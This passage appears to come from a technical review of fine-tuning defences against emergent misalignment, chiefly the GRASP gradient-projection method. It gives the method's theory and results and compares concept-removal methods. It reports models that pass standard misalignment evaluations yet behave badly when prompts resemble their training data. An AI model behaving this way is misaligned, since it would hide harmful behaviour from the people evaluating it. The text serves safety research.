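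They start from a causal graph in which the confounder is the intent of whoever created the dataset, C. In the insecure-code data, C determines both the task T (writing flawed code) and the persona S (someone who hides the flaws on purpose). Fine-tuning then teaches the model both. They write the model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, including those unrelated to code. GRASP is motivated by the graph but doesn't use front-door or back-door adjustment. Averaging over the training examples couldn't separate the persona from the task, because every example has the same persona.

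GRASP instead fine-tunes the model twice:

1. Fine-tune with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, apply singular value decomposition to the change ΔW and keep only the strongest component, u vᵀ.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model. At every step, remove that component from the gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, u vᵀ⟩ u vᵀ.

The second run can therefore change the weights in almost any direction except the one that changed most in the first.

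### When is the strongest change the harmful one?

The identification theorem splits each example's gradient into a spurious part and a task part, and treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of the gradients. It makes three assumptions:

- Coherence: the spurious part has the same direction u_S v_Sᵀ in every example and varies only in size, with an average size of ᾱ.
- Task complexity: the average task gradient μ is spread roughly evenly over r separate components, as it might be if the task covered many kinds of coding flaw. The rest of the task gradient is random noise of size up to τ.
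- Surprise: ᾱ is much larger than both the overall size of μ, written ‖μ‖, and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The reasoning is that the pre-trained model didn't expect the persona to accompany the task, so learning this link requires large changes.

If u and v are the directions GRASP finds, then

|u · u_S| |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (ᾱ√r) − O(τ / (ᾱ√N)).

A value of 1 means a perfect match. If ᾱ is 10 times ‖μ‖ and the task has 25 components, the bound is 0.96 before the noise term. The bound falls to zero, and so guarantees nothing, if ᾱ equals ‖μ‖ and the task has 4 components. Under a second theorem, the projection removes nearly all of the spurious gradient and at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the task gradient.

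Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked whether the weight changes had a dominant component. In their medical experiment, the largest singular value was on average 2.3 times the second largest. If we take the second largest as the strength of the strongest task component, the argument behind the theorem guarantees a match of only 1 − 2/2.3 ≈ 0.13. In the political experiment, the ratio was 2.8, so the guaranteed match is about 0.29. The actual match may be much better, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

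The dominant component could also represent what the model needs to learn for the task. Suppose the target task is to tell thick beaks from thin ones, and learning it mostly changes one direction. GRASP would find and block that direction. The algorithm removes the strongest component even when the method's assumptions fail, although Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the method correctly identifies nothing in that case because the bound becomes vacuous. They suggest inspecting the component before deciding whether to remove it, which brings back some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

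### Results on three datasets

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first tested GRASP on insecure code with a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They asked the model each of eight general questions 100 times. The task score is the share of code completions with security flaws, so a higher score means the model learned more of what the dataset was meant to teach.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
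|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | not given | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection with labels, 1 pass | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection with labels, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

(The misaligned percentages exclude incoherent answers. Without that exclusion, ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.1% and GRASP still scored 0%.)

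GRASP did best on this test. Its lead over CAFT in misalignment is small, since its zero misaligned answers out of 800 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Its lead in task score is clearer, though the CAFT figures appear to come from the earlier paper rather than a new run under the same conditions.

The other two experiments used a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. One dataset had 7,049 conversations with subtly bad medical advice. The other had 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them politically right-leaning and the rest neutral. In both experiments, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared GRASP with two ways of ablating the direction GRASP had found, either during training, as CAFT does, or only when the finished model answers.

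| Method | Medical: misaligned answers elsewhere | Medical: task score (0–5) | Finance: right-leaning answers on politics | Finance: advice score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | not given | not given | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Ablation when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
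| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

On the medical data, GRASP cut misalignment to about a fifth without reducing the task score (how closely the model imitated the dataset's style). Ablation during training left more misalignment than GRASP but had a higher task score. Ablation when answering left the least misalignment, but the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions and engaged with only a third of the medical ones.

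In the finance experiment, GRASP more than halved the political drift, and the model gave better advice than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. But its advice scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning and only 0.99 with GRASP. Fine-tuning on these posts was harmful on both measures, and GRASP undid only part of the damage.

### Does the behaviour stay suppressed?

The general questions could miss some of the remaining misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three other remedies: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and adding prompts that make the bad behaviour look acceptable. Models often passed the standard questions but behaved badly when a prompt resembled the training data. For example, when 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions,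 but 22.3% of the time when it was instructed to format its answers like code.

They did not test CAFT or GRASP, which act on the model's internals and may behave differently. But GRASP's 0% score on insecure code comes from the standard questions, so repeating the test with code-like prompts is an obvious next step.

Dubiński and colleagues also weaken one argument for GRASP's causal account. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that the same insecure code caused no emergent misalignment when the users in the dataset asked for it for educational purposes, and they take this as evidence that the persona, not the code, is responsible. But Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after this educational training when the test prompts contained cues from it. The educational framing affects when the misalignment appears, but it didn't make the data harmless.

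Longer training can also restore the behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that constraining a fixed set of internal features reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. It also returned with labelled gradient projection in the insecure-code test, rising from 0.6% to 3.3% with a second pass. With GRASP, it had not returned after three passes.

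Other defences have drawbacks too. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five, not including CAFT. Penalising changes in the model's outputs prevented emergent misalignment but hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required very different behaviour from the original model's. Adding the unwanted direction during training, so that the model doesn't need to learn it, worked well in ordinary fine-tuning but could prevent a model from learning when it was trained on rewards (reinforcement learning). The best overall results came from mixing harmless examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. Given what Dubiński and colleagues found about mixed data, this defence also needs testing with prompts that resemble the harmful examples.

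### Removing more than the harmful feature

Suppression can damage a useful feature if the removed direction is slightly wrong. Suppose a network represents beak shape and feeders as two numbers, and thick-beaked birds often appear at feeders in the data. A classifier trained to detect feeders may use both numbers, giving a direction of (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing this direction from a thick-beaked bird without a feeder, (1, 0), changes its beak value from 1 to 0.64. For a thick-beaked bird at a feeder, (1, 1), the beak value falls to 0.16. A species classifier that used only the beak value would now be sensitive to feeders.

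Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough to detect it perfectly. In their experiments with text classifiers, as the correlation between the concept and the task grew, removal destroyed more of the useful features, until the classifier performed no better than chance. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) reports the same trend for existing removal methods and proposes one that better separates the concept's features from the useful ones.

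The method used to estimate the direction greatly affects its accuracy. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) added a green box to artificial pictures of birds and measured how the network's activations changed. They then compared this change with the estimated direction for the box, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. A linear classifier trained on the original data gave a similarity of only 0.04. A different method, applied to pairs of pictures with and without the box, reached 0.82.

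Removing a feature from every input can do harm, even if its direction has been identified perfectly. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that uses the stripes on hurdles to recognise horses. Removing the stripe feature would correct this error but would also make it harder for the network to recognise zebras. They propose suppressing a feature only under set conditions, such as when the network predicts a particular class or when a detector finds the unwanted object.

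GRASP avoids part of this problem because it leaves existing representations unchanged and only blocks new reliance on them, but for the same reason it can't correct reliance inherited from pre-training. In the earlier two-feature classifier, pre-training left a weight of 3 on feeders. If GRASP identified the feeder direction, it would hold that weight at 3 even when the target photographs contradicted it. CAFT would have a similar effect, since a feature ablated throughout training gives its weight no gradient. Unless the ablation continued after training, the weight of 3 would affect predictions again.

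### What each method has to know

The methods differ most in what someone must know before starting:

| Method | Knowledge required | Inherited reliance | Newly learned reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced fine-tuning data | The harmful feature's name, and labels for it | Often reduced | Often reduced |
| CFT | The class's proper parts and their location | Reduced in ImageNet classifiers | Not tested |
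| CAFT | A direction labelled as unwanted | Probably unchanged | Reduced |
| GRASP | No name or location | Probably unchanged | Reduced |
| Conditional suppression | Examples with and without the harmful feature, and when to suppress it | Reduced while active | Reduced while active |

CFT is unusual because it requires knowledge of the right features instead of the harmful one, which is an advantage for someone who downloads a network without knowing its flaws. Its masks can't help if the misleading feature is on the object itself, such as a texture that the network associates with the wrong class.

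GRASP needs the least knowledge, but it assumes instead that the strongest change is harmful. Checking this assumption still means testing for side effects, which requires some idea of what to look for.

### Suppression doesn't build rare features

None of these methods directly teaches a network a feature that pre-training neglected. CFT comes closest because L_parts increases the relevance of named parts. In the ablation, L_parts added about 2 points on ImageNet-R and 1 point on ImageNet-Sketch, but almost nothing on ImageNet-A. However, a network can give a throat patch more relevance and still represent two species' throats almost identically. L_class can't correct this because its target is the network's own prediction, so if the network confuses the two species, the loss reinforces the confusion.

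When a network neglects a rare feature because it relies on a spurious one, suppressing the spurious feature could indirectly help it learn the rare one. If feeders predict the species in the target photographs, blanking them out leaves errors that the network can reduce only by using something else, perhaps the throat. But if the network learns the throat poorly because it relies on the wing, as Yang and colleagues suggest, suppressing the wing would sacrifice a useful feature to train another. Concept-Tuning's crops avoid this because they leave the wing available for the final prediction.
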